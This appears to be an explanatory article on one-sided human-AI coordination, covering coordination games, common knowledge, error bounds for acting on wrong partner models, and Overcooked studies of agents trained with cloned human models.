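# One-sided adaptation: human-AI coordination when only the AI models its partner

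## What coordination requires and what one-sided adaptation means

Human-AI coordination is the problem of getting a person and an AI system to act in ways that fit together. A robot and a worker carrying a table need to settle which end goes through the door first. A person and a program sharing a kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked need to avoid both running for the same onion. Usually several ways of doing the job would work, and coordination fails only when the two partners pick different ones. Two people can talk, remember what they did last time, and form a fair idea of what the other expects. An AI system may share very little of that background with its human partner. One response is one-sided adaptation, in which the AI predicts what the person will do and fits its own actions to the prediction, while the person acts as they please.

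### A game with two right answers

Most of the difficulty of coordination appears in a simple two-player game. Each player chooses A or B without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 10 if both choose A and 6 if both choose B. If they choose differently, both get 0.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **You play A** | 10 each | 0 each |
| **You play B** | 0 each | 6 each |

A best response is the action that scores highest given what the partner does. Here the best response is to match the partner's action, so the game has two Nash equilibria, combinations in which each player is already making a best response to the other. In one both players choose A, and in the other both choose B. Both would gain by switching from B to A together, but a player who switches alone drops from 6 to 0. Both equilibria fit the description the economist Roger Myerson (2009) gives in *Learning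 from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, where an equilibrium is a prediction that everyone can believe and that rational players will then fulfill.

A player's better action depends on the probability *p* that they assign to the partner playing A. Playing A earns 10*p* on average and playing B earns 6(1 − *p*), so A is better only when *p* is above 3/8. A player who puts the chance at 30 percent should play B (which earns 4.2 on average, against 3 for A), even though both players would prefer to coordinate on A. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), treated this threshold as a measure of how hard an equilibrium is to reach.

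Standard game theory cannot derive that two sensible players would choose A, though most people will find it obvious. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, analyze games with this structure under the name Hi-Lo. A player has a reason to choose A only if there is reason to expect the partner to choose A. The partner is in the same position, so the reasoning is circular, and it supports B equally well.

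Gold and Colman reject the argument that a player should choose A because, if the partner is equally likely to choose A or B, A gives an average of 5 and B an average of 3. If the argument were sound, the partner could use it too and would choose A for certain, which contradicts the assumption that both choices are equally likely. They prefer team reasoning, in which each player asks "what should *we* do?" and then does their part. This leads to A, but it requires both players to know that both reason this way, which again raises the question of what each can expect of the other.

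This becomes a practical problem when someone's past experience with B keeps A from looking obvious to them. Suppose a person has played B with every previous partner and has never seen A work. B is then the sensible choice for that person, and the pair will get 6 unless something changes.

### What usually settles the choice

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) considered a couple who lose each other in a department store with no plan for where to meet. Neither can rely on prediction alone, because each will go wherever they expect the other to go. They need a place that stands out to both of them, and that each can trust to stand out to the other. Schelling called this a focal point. It has to be conspicuous and, just as important, unique, but it need not be the best option or a fair one. If the store has several lost-and-found desks,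 for example, the couple won't know which one to go to.

Lewis adopted this idea and added two other sources of matching expectations. The simplest is agreement, where the players talk beforehand. The other is precedent, which Lewis regarded as a kind of salience because an option stands out if it worked last time. His example comes from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people called back, neither got through, and if both waited, they stayed cut off. Residents came to rely on the original caller calling back, though the reverse rule would have worked nearly as well.

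Precedent is less reliable between unfamiliar partners because they may draw different rules from it. Suppose I called you yesterday, the line went dead, and I called back. If you call me today and the line goes dead, yesterday's precedent could mean that I should call back or that the original caller should, which is now you. Lewis pointed out that any precedent fits endlessly many rules, and that people can still coordinate because they mostly notice the same ones. An AI system that has learned from different experience may not notice those.

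A precedent that takes hold in a group becomes a convention. A convention is one of several ways to do a joint task, and it works only if both sides follow it. In Lewis's first definition, everyone conforms to the regularity, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. A convention can be a poor one. Lewis's hunters could catch a stag together, but if each always hunts rabbits because the others do, hunting rabbits is their convention. Likewise, playing B is the convention in a population that plays B.

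### Common knowledge, and where the regress comes from

Lewis's fuller definition adds that all of this must be common knowledge, which requires more than everyone knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who each know that their instructor will be late. This is only mutual knowledge, because each student may think nobody else has heard. If one of them announces it aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If E(*x*) means "everyone knows *x*", then mutual knowledge is E(*x*), and common knowledge is the whole series E(*x*), E(E(*x*)), E(E(E(*x*))), ...

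The A/B game shows why anyone would require so much for coordination. Two players reason about each other, and I am one of them, deciding whether to play A.

1. I should play A only if I am confident enough that you will play A.
2. You will play A only if you are confident enough that I will. So I need to expect that you expect A from me.
3. You will expect A from me only if you think I expect A from you. So I need to expect that you expect that I expect A from you.
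4. The same question comes up about that expectation, and about the next.

Common knowledge that both will play A answers every line of the list at once. It also seems to be something no finite mind could have, as Lewis recognized. He remarked that people rarely hold expectations beyond about the fourth order, and he built his account on what people have *reason* to believe, whether or not they ever think it through. In computer science, *Common knowledge revisited* presents the same difficulty as a paradox, in which common knowledge is both necessary for coordinated action and impossible to achieve in practical settings. Stopping at some high but finite level does not obviously help. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) cites a result of the economist Ariel Rubinstein that "almost common" knowledge can lead to very different play from common knowledge.

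Yet people coordinate all the time, so the requirement must be too strong in some way. Several philosophers have made this objection to Lewis's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reports Tyler Burge's case of an isolated people who believe theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional. The A/B game also suggests that the requirement is too strong. A player needs to be more than 3/8 confident that the partner will play A, and that confidence can come from any sufficient evidence, including a long record of the partner playing A.

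The regress arises because each player's choice depends on what they expect of the other. If one player's choice doesn't depend on this, there is no regress. Lewis noted in passing that if one party makes a public promise so binding that they will keep it whatever happens, the others go along. He thought this removed the coordination problem rather than solving it. A person with a firm habit has much the same effect without promising anything. If someone will play B regardless, a partner needs to know only that to match them.

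### One side models, the other need not

In one-sided adaptation, the AI models its human partner and adjusts to them. The human may well have a model of the AI too, but the designer assumes nothing about it. Mutual modeling, by contrast, relies on each side having a model of the other, including what the other expects.

In the A/B game, an AI and a human can coordinate without common ground, meaning information that the partners share and take each other to share. The payoffs depend only on whether the actions match, so an AI that correctly predicts the human will play B can match by playing B. The entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes the view that joint activities are impossible without the right common ground. That is too strong for this game, but it is more plausible when the human is also watching the AI and choosing accordingly.

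Research on ad hoc teamwork, the design of agents that can join teams of strangers, starts from nearly the same set-up. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists its assumptions: the agent cannot arrange anything with its teammates in advance, it cannot rewrite how they behave, and all of them share an objective. The teammates may still learn, and the agent's actions may influence them.

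*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, found that the human adapted to the AI more often than the AI adapted to the human. Of the 27 works to which it could assign a direction of adaptation, only the human adapted in 12, only the AI in 8, and both in 7.

"The AI models the human" can mean quite different things. In the simplest version, the AI starts with a human model, which predicts what the human will do in each situation, and does not revise it. A more flexible AI updates its predictions during play. It might begin with several hypothetical types of partner, such as one who always plays B and one who tends to try A, and adjust how likely it considers each type as it observes the partner's moves. Both AIs use first-order models, which predict what the partner will do. A second-order model predicts how the partner will change in response to the AI's own behavior.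 An AI with only a first-order model of a B-player can do no better than play B. With a second-order model, it can also estimate whether playing A for a few rounds, giving up 6 in payoff each time, would get the person to switch to A.

The human can differ just as much. Some people keep habits that serve a purpose. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single person can have conventions, which are arbitrary patterns that coordinate them with their past and future selves. Someone who always puts the knives in the left-hand drawer relies on such a convention, and a helpful robot breaks it by starting to put them in the right-hand drawer.

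Other people learn from results alone. They repeat what worked well and drop what worked badly, without considering what kind of partner produced those results. If their partner keeps playing A, they notice only that B has stopped working.

Some people do model the AI. Suppose the AI always plays whatever the human played in the previous round, and the human, after a long run of B, works this out. Staying with B earns 6 a round. Switching to A earns 0 in the first round, while the AI is still playing B, and 10 in every round after that. Switching has earned less in total after two rounds (10 against 12) but more after three (20 against 18). This human is steering the AI, although the design did not require them to understand it. If the AI in turn models the human as someone who steers, the two are modeling each other and the regress returns.

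### Who leads, and how deeply each side reasons

In that example the human is the leader, who holds to a course of action, and the AI is the follower, which best-responds to it. When the leader picks the course with the highest payoff given how the follower will respond, the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium. A leader in the A/B game who can count on a best-responding follower will choose A, since A leads to 10 and B to 6, and this choice settles which of the two equilibria they reach. Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2014), in *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, propose that people solve such games by reasoning as if they moved first and their partner could anticipate their choice.

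Leading takes no particular cleverness. Schelling imagined someone with a radio that can send but not receive, who announces where he is and says he will wait there. The other person has to walk over. A human who plays B out of habit leads in the same way, and an AI that only best-responds will follow them to a payoff of 6.

The A/B game is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward, so who leads doesn't affect fairness. All that matters is whether the leader chooses A. In a general-sum game, the players' interests overlap only partly. Suppose matching on A gives the human 10 and the AI 6, while matching on B gives the human 6 and the AI 10. Both still want to match, but whoever leads can get the 10 by choosing the option they prefer.

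Pulford and colleagues also describe a theory that sorts players by levels of reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, and each higher level best-responds to players at the levels below it. In the A/B game, level 1 plays A because 5 beats 3, and every higher level also plays A. If the level-0 player habitually plays B instead, every higher level plays B. Deeper reasoning does not help if it starts from a wrong assumption about the partner. Pulford and colleagues object that the theory has everyone above level 0 assume that their partners reason less deeply than they do, which is implausible as a general account of people. An AI makes the same assumption when it adapts to a person it treats as acting from habit. The assumption may be roughly right if the person does keep a habit, but it is wrong if they have noticed that the AI copies them.

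Researchers disagree about whether one side's modeling can be enough. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) observes that people attribute mental states to AI systems while the systems only build statistical predictions of people, and argues that effective collaboration requires support for *mutual* adaptation. The alternative view is that most joint tasks will succeed if the AI predicts the human and responds well enough. Choosing between these views requires knowing how often a pair succeeds in matching when only the AI models its partner, whether the pair reaches the better equilibrium or settles for the familiar one, and whether the success lasts once the human begins to change in response to the AI.

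## When one side's best response is enough

If a person's way of playing is fixed and the AI knows it, the AI can treat the person's choices as part of the situation, like the layout of a kitchen, and look for the action that works best given those choices. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this when they trained agents for Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They put a model of human play inside the simulator and trained a single agent there, treating the model's moves as part of the environment.

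Suppose a person in the A/B game plays B 90 percent of the time. Playing B earns the AI 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 on average, and playing A earns 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the AI plays B. No other behavior would earn more with this person. If the AI imitated them by also playing B 90 percent of the time, choosing independently, it would average only 4.96. The person needs no beliefs about the AI, so there is no regress of expectations.

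The AI doesn't need to know the person precisely either. Given the 3/8 threshold for A, the AI should play B whenever the probability that the person plays B exceeds 62.5 percent, so it should do the same at 70 percent as at 99 percent. *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a general definition. Two ways of playing are strategically equivalent if they have the same best responses, and an agent needs to know only which equivalence class its partner belongs to. In one example, the partner has three actions, C, D and E. The agent earns 1 by playing A against C or E, or by playing B against D, and otherwise earns nothing. It needs to know only whether D is more likely than C and E combined.

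The AI also doesn't have to be sure which kind of person it faces, at least for a single round. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) prove in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* that a strategy's expected payoff against a range of possible partners equals its payoff against their average strategy. Suppose the AI thinks the person is equally likely to play B always or 40 percent of the time. The average probability of B is 70 percent, so the AI should play B.

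The person's habit still limits what the pair can earn, however well the AI responds. The limit is 5.4 with this person, but the same AI would average 9 with someone who played A 90 percent of the time.

### What two players must know for an equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what players have to know for their play to be a Nash equilibrium. By their definitions, a player is rational if they maximize their payoff given their beliefs, and knows something if they give it probability 1.

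Their simplest result follows almost directly from the definition of Nash equilibrium. If each player is rational and knows their own payoffs and the other's action, the actions form a Nash equilibrium, even if neither player knows what the other knows.

A second result covers two players, Rowena and Colin, who are each unsure what the other will do. Each has a conjecture, which is a probability distribution over the other's actions. The two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know both sets of payoffs, know that both are rational, and know both conjectures. Any action that Colin thinks Rowena might choose must be a best response to her conjecture about him, because he knows her payoffs, knows her conjecture, and knows that she is rational. The same reasoning applies with the names exchanged. This two-player result doesn't require common knowledge. With three or more players,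 the theorem requires common knowledge of the conjectures and a common prior, meaning that the players' beliefs differ only because their information does.

One-sided adaptation keeps the AI's half of the simplest result and drops the human's half.

| | Equilibrium, when each knows the other's action | Equilibrium, when each has only a conjecture | One-sided adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The AI** | Is rational; knows its own payoffs and the human's action | Is rational; knows both sets of payoffs, that the human is rational, and what the human expects from it | Is rational; knows its own payoffs and how the human plays |
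| **The human** | Is rational; knows their own payoffs and the AI's action | Is rational; knows both sets of payoffs, that the AI is rational, and what the AI expects from them | No conditions |

The AI also no longer needs to know whether the human is rational or what the human expects from it, as long as it has a good enough record of how the human plays.

Without the conditions on the human, the outcome is an equilibrium only if the human's action is also a best response to the AI's. This holds for someone who always plays B, because the AI then plays B too, and B is the best response to B. Aumann and Brandenburger point out that players can blunder into an equilibrium like this without knowing much of anything. Someone who plays B 90 percent of the time is not best responding. The AI always plays B, so the person's occasional A earns nothing, and always playing B would raise their average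 from 5.4 to 6. If the person chooses at random, the AI's best response is A, which averages 5, and the person could double that by always playing A.

A pair can sometimes miss an equilibrium without losing much. Two players who both choose B can meet all of Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions and still get 6, so mutual knowledge would not have led them to choose A. An equilibrium does provide stability, because neither player can gain by changing alone. A person who notices that their occasional A never works has a reason to stop playing it, and once they do, the AI's model of them is out of date.

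### Assuming the worst and assuming the best

When the AI does not know how the person plays, its designer has to make an assumption, and a natural one is that the other player will play optimally. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to illustrate why this assumption is safe against an opponent but risky with a teammate. In each tree, the AI chooses left or right, and then the human does.

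The first game is zero-sum, so whatever the AI gains the human loses. The AI goes right, expecting the human to reply with the move that limits the AI to 3, but the human makes a mistake and the AI gets 7. The second game is common-payoff. The AI goes left because a good reply from the human would give both of them 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

In both cases, the AI wrongly assumed that the human would play optimally. An optimal opponent is the worst case, so an AI that prepares for one can only gain from the human's mistakes. The same assumption is risky with a teammate because it relies on the best case, and the AI may choose a branch that succeeds only if the human plays it correctly.

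Carroll and colleagues give an example from Overcooked, where players put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it out on a plate. One soup is ready and another pot still needs an onion. Given where the two are standing, the person should add the onion while the AI fetches a plate, but the person is visibly heading for a plate. If the AI assumes the person plays optimally, it will expect them to turn around for the onion and will keep going for a plate too.

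Ganzfried and Sun explain that an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees at least a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The A/B game also has a safe strategy, in which the AI plays A 3/8 of the time and B the rest of the time. It averages 3.75 whether the person plays A or B, well below the 6 that even the worse convention yields. To do better than the safe strategy, the AI has to know something about its partner.

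Even in zero-sum games, only the belief that the opponent is optimal is harmless in this way. A player who acts on it can still miss opportunities, since equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors gains nothing from an opponent who has played rock a thousand times in a row. An AI that tries to exploit such a habit gives up the guarantee, so a wrong model can hurt it. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested an agent that immediately best-responded to a partial model of its opponent in Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker. Against one opponent, it did 0.66 chips a hand worse than equilibrium play would have secured.

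### What a wrong prediction costs

The payoff lost by relying on a wrong human model has a simple upper limit. Let all payoffs lie between 0 and *U*, and let *d* be the total variation distance between the person's true play and the predicted play. This distance is the largest difference between the true and predicted probabilities of any set of actions. With only two actions, *d* is the size of the error in the predicted probability of B.

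For any one action by the AI, the true and predicted average payoffs differ by at most *Ud*, because the prediction misplaces at most *d* of the probability, and moving probability changes the average by at most *U* times the amount moved. The next step is to compare the action that is really best with the one the AI chooses because it looks best under the prediction.

1. The really best action looks at most *Ud* worse under the prediction than it is.
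2. The chosen action looks at least as good as that one under the prediction, or the AI would not have chosen it.
3. The chosen action is in truth at most *Ud* worse than it looks.

In total, the AI loses at most 2*Ud* by acting on the wrong model. Lobel and Parr (2024) use the same steps in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* for agents that plan over many moves with an inaccurate model. Ganzfried and Sun conclude that, in a single round, a best response to a slightly wrong model does only slightly worse.

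Suppose the AI predicts that the person will play B with probability 0.65, and the true probability is 0.55. The AI plays B because it expects 3.9 from B and 3.5 from A. At the true probability, B earns 3.3 on average and A would have earned 4.5, so the loss is 1.2, which is below the limit of 2 × 10 × 0.1 = 2.

The limit is higher than the loss partly because matching on B pays only 6. An error of 0.1 can lower the AI's expected payoff by at most 1.6 in this game, but by the full 2 if matching on B also paid 10. The same error does no harm if the AI predicts a 0.95 chance that the person plays B and the true chance is 0.85, because B is still the right choice. Accuracy matters most for people whose play is close to the 62.5 percent threshold, so a human model's average error rate is a poor guide to how much payoff the AI will lose by using it.

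### Why errors grow over a long task

Each round of the A/B game starts afresh, so a loss of 1.2 per round adds up to 120 over 100 rounds. In a kitchen, each step determines where the next one begins. If the AI predicts that the person will go right and the person goes left, they end up in a situation the AI didn't plan for, and its predictions about later steps start from the wrong place.

Lobel and Parr's analysis applies here because a person whose play is fixed can be treated as part of the environment. If each prediction is off by at most *d*, the true and predicted courses of play still overlap by at least (1 − *d*)<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* steps. If the payoff at each step is between 0 and 1, the AI's estimate of the payoff at step *t* can then be wrong by up to 1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*t*</sup>. For *d* = 0.01, these errors add up to at most 0.53 out of a possible 10 over 10 steps. Over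 100 steps they can reach 37 out of a possible 100, which is about seventy times as much error for a task ten times as long. As in a single round, the loss from acting on the wrong model can be twice the error.

This calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate everywhere, which is optimistic for a model learned from recordings. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) describes how a program that imitates an expert with small errors drifts into situations missing from the recordings, makes larger errors there, and drifts further. A human model fitted to recorded actions has the same weakness. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding high scores, will exploit this weakness. An agent can score well in training by steering toward situations where the model wrongly predicts that the human will help. The problem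 can be worse for robots because their movements vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task in such settings.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, derive a guaranteed minimum score for an AI paired with a person who resembles one of its training partners. If the person's probability for every action is always within a fraction *ε* of that partner's, the pair will score at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*T*</sup> times what the AI scored with the partner, where *T* is the number of steps. Their Overcooked games last 400 steps, so even if *ε* is only 1 percent, the guaranteed minimum is less than 2 percent of the AI's score with the training partner.

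Such a weak guarantee poorly predicts how a real pair will do, because it has to cover tasks in which a single wrong guess can't be undone. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the rapid growth of errors to an inability to recover from mistakes. In Overcooked, two players who block each other can often recover within a few steps, as long as one gives way.

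## Training an agent against a model of human play

The cooking game Overcooked requires a more detailed model of the person than the A/B game, where one probability is enough, because the AI has to predict what its partner will do in every situation that can come up. Carroll and colleagues fitted the human model for their agents to recordings of people playing, then tested the agents with simulated and real partners.

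### The kitchen and its rules

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, with two cooks on a small grid. A soup takes three onions and 20 timesteps in the pot. Each soup they deliver to the serving area earns both players 20 points, so this is a common-payoff game. At every timestep, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them, for example to pick up an onion. A standard test game lasts 400 timesteps.

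The five kitchens, or layouts, make coordination difficult in different ways.

| Layout | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | The cooks share a tight space and easily collide |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | Each cook is better placed for some jobs, so the pair should divide the work accordingly |
| **Coordination Ring** | The cooks have to travel between two corners of a ring without blocking each other |
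| **Forced Coordination** | Neither cook can serve a soup alone |
| **Counter Circuit** | Passing onions across the counter is a good strategy, but carrying them around it is the obvious one |

### From recorded games to a trained agent

Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each layout, in four steps.

1. They recorded pairs of people playing together. After discarding incomplete games and very poor ones, they had between 12 and 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 timesteps long.
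2. They divided the games at random into two sets and fitted a human model to each by behavior cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded actions. The model is a small neural network that takes in the current situation and gives a probability for each of the six possible actions. Fitting adjusts the network so that the actions people really took become more probable.
3. They put one of the two models in the kitchen as a partner and trained an agent with it by reinforcement learning.
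4. They tested the agent with the other model, which it had never met.

The second model is for testing the agent. An agent can learn the quirks of the model it trains with, which would inflate its score if it were tested with the same model.

Both models took as input a list of 64 hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest onion, because there were too few games to learn from the full state of the kitchen. They tended to get stuck, so a model that stayed in one place for three timesteps took a random action. When paired with copies of themselves, most of the models scored about as well as an average person in the first three layouts and much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

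In most layouts, an agent that trained with the human model from the start never learned to cook, because it could collect points while the model did the work. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, and gradually replaced the copies with the human model. They could skip self-play in Forced Coordination, because an agent can't score there without contributing.

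### Results with a simulated partner

Carroll and colleagues compared this human-aware agent mainly with two agents trained without human data. One was trained by self-play and the other by population-based training, in which three agents trained with one another and an altered copy of the best regularly replaced the worst. They also tested the cloned training model itself as an agent, along with a "gold standard" agent trained directly with the test model so that it had no wrong expectations about its partner.

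The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. They did much worse with the test model, and struggled to match even the clone, which only imitated people. The human-aware agent beat both and came closer to the gold standard.

The gold standard helps to separate two reasons for a low score. Its score fell below what two self-play agents achieve together because a slow partner limits even a perfectly informed agent. Any loss below the gold standard comes from poor coordination, which for the human-aware agent results from having trained with a slightly wrong human model. But in Asymmetric Advantages, with one of the two starting positions, a team of an AI agent and the test model outscored a team of two AI agents. Carroll and colleagues take this as a sign that the human model's role is hard to learn by reinforcement learning.

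On two of the layouts, Carroll and colleagues also tried planners, which search ahead for the best sequence of moves. The first planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, made one move, and planned again after observing its partner's move. It did badly when paired with the test model, largely because its plans assumed an efficient partner. A second planner used a human model to predict the partner. Its score improved when it had the exact test model, but when it had the training model, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

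These loops depended on the planner and its partner always taking their most probable action, a simplification that kept the search manageable. Without randomness, a pair that returns to an earlier situation will repeat the same moves forever. The human-aware agent had trained with the same imperfect model but did not get stuck this way, presumably because its partner's moves still varied. A small prediction error can therefore leave a pair stuck for almost the whole game, but only if nothing interrupts the loop.

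### Results with real people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five layouts with one kind of agent (self-play, population-trained or human-aware). An analysis of variance, which compares differences between groups with the variation within them, showed that the kind of agent affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise tests, the human-aware agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

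The evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears from these figures. The number 224 is far larger than 60 because the analysis counted games, and games by the same person are not independent. Carroll and colleagues also removed 41 games as uncooperative, mainly because the players seemed to be obstructing the AI to see what would break it. With those games included, F fell to 4.10 and the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). Excluding these games is reasonable in a study of coordination, but a deployed system would also meet such players.

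The human-aware agent beat its rivals in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its success seems to have depended on how well the clone modeled people. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one starting position of Asymmetric Advantages, both the clone and the training were good, and people playing with the agent outscored pairs of people. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model of people, and Carroll and colleagues attribute the agent's weaker results there to this.

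The advantage was also smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people can work out how an agent behaves and adjust to it, which the test model could not do. This would most help the self-play and population-trained agents, whose habits leave more to adjust to. If so, the simulation measured one-sided adaptation with a fixed partner, while people in the user study made up for some of the AI's failures. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* that people can hide an agent's faults by doing the work themselves, so the researchers asked players for ratings as well as recording scores.

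In a later experiment, reported in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026), 23 people played 20 games of Cramped Room with a self-play agent. Scores should rise if people learn to work around such an agent, but theirs stayed flat, while 18 pairs of people improved steadily. McDonald and Gonzalez think the people playing with the agent were probably learning, but that this hardly raised their scores because the agent could do most of the cooking alone.

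### How the agents behaved

Carroll and colleagues describe several differences in play, which they present as speculation. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot. People used both, so the agent would wait for its partner to collect soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. The human-aware agent used both pots, depending on the situation.

In Coordination Ring, the agents trained without human data usually expected traffic to move in one direction during a given part of the task. If a person came the other way, the two collided repeatedly until the person gave way. The human-aware agent could lead or follow. It took the shorter route when carrying a plate to collect a soup, even if someone was in the way, but tended to adapt to the person's chosen route when carrying onions.

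People also adapted to the agents. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents kept to one path to the serving area even when a person was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. The human-aware agent could not take advantage of this. Its training partner never adapted to it, so it could not learn that a person might. It has only a first-order model of its partner, and researchers have had to train agents with partners that adapt to get past this limit.

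The finding about pots may not generalize. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained their own agent against a model cloned from human play and measured how often it used each pot. The agent strongly preferred one pot, whereas people used the two almost equally.

### What cloned humans get wrong

Behavior cloning trains a model to predict recorded actions, and a model can do this well without being able to do the task. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) fitted one clone to a simulated human's games from many kitchen layouts, giving it the full state of the kitchen rather than hand-picked features. The clone predicted the simulated human's actions about as well as clones that could cook, but when paired with itself, it started the task, got stuck, and scored zero in all five test kitchens.

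People in Overcooked stand still for about 55 percent of timesteps, because the game runs faster than they can react. A clone can get a good average prediction score by overestimating how often people wait. Its errors fall on the rarer moments an agent has to plan around, when someone picks up an onion or serves a soup.

An agent trained against this clone did worse with the simulated human than an agent trained by self-play. A bad human model can therefore be less useful than assuming that the partner plays optimally. Yang and colleagues improved the clone by starting from the network of a self-play agent, which could already cook, and then fitting it to the human data, because they reasoned that people are closer to optimal than to random. Agents trained against the improved clones had the best scores in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes by small margins.

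A single clone is also poor at representing a varied group of people. Suppose half the players go clockwise around the ring and half go counterclockwise. A clone with no memory may pick a new direction at every step and turn back halfway, which neither kind of player does. One remedy is to use several clones. According to Strouse and colleagues, *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) found that this made agents more robust with new artificial partners. Liang and colleagues instead trained a model that draws a style of play at the start of each game and keeps to it.

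### Does the training partner have to resemble a human?

A model cloned from human play also varies its moves, so an agent that trains with it encounters more situations than one that trains with a copy of itself. This variety may explain the benefit, in which case any erratic partner would have worked just as well.

Carroll and colleagues raised this possibility and gave two reasons for doubting it. Population-based training is supposed to make agents robust, but it failed in much the same way as self-play. Planners can work out a move even in unfamiliar situations, but the planner that assumed an optimal partner also failed.

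The argument from population-based training is weak. The population had only three agents, and Strouse and colleagues note that agents who train together for a shared reward tend to end up playing alike. The planner is better evidence, because it failed from wrong expectations about its partner, not from unfamiliar situations. Still, this shows only that wrong expectations hurt a planner's performance, and the trained agents may have failed for a different reason.

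Strouse and colleagues later varied the training partners without using any human data. They trained 32 self-play agents separately, saved each at three levels of skill, and trained a new agent to play with the whole collection. In a study with 114 people, this agent outscored one trained with a model cloned from human play, which in turn outscored self-play. This matched the 2019 ranking, but it also showed that an agent can beat self-play without a human model. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged cloning, since Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per layout and used half of that data to fit the training partner.

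In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the robustness explanation more directly. They trained ten self-play agents per layout and paired each with the others. They then trained ten more whose practice games began in situations taken from games between different agents. These agents still practiced only with copies of themselves, so they had no chance to agree on shared conventions.

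| Layout | Ordinary self-play: with own copy | Ordinary self-play: with other agents | Varied starts: with own copy | Varied starts: with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

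The first two layouts posed no problem even without the varied starts. In Forced Coordination, the varied starts removed nearly all of the loss from playing with other agents. In Coordination Ring, they doubled the score with other agents, but a gap of 71 points remained. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures with new partners in Overcooked come mostly from unfamiliar situations and only to a small degree from incompatible conventions. That seems right for Forced Coordination but less clear for Coordination Ring. The test also favored the varied starts, because the starting situations came from games among the same agents that later had to play together, and no people took part.

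Carroll and colleagues had suggested that training a single agent on arbitrary kitchen layouts might force self-play to produce more general habits. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did nearly this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that can generate about 10<sup>17</sup> different layouts. Their agent then played with 80 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, which it had not seen before. It outscored an agent trained by the method of Strouse and colleagues, even though that agent had practiced on those layouts.

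The highest-scoring agent in the study had trained in self-play with a partly random partner while learning to predict that partner's moves. This result roughly fits the robustness explanation, although learning to predict the partner's moves may also have helped. People still preferred the agent trained on many kitchens, which bumped into them less often. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports good results with 40 people for agents trained with varied and imperfect artificial partners.

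For the original five layouts, robustness probably explains much of what the human model seemed to contribute in 2019. Human data matters more when people can choose what to make. Liang and colleagues added tomatoes to a version of Counter Circuit, so that a pair could make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient could ruin the dish. In their study with 80 people, the agent trained against a cloned human did better on this new layout than any existing method that used only artificial partners. An agent trained on both human and artificial data did better still, beating the best existing method by 43 percent on the new layout and by 60 percent on the ordinary Counter Circuit.

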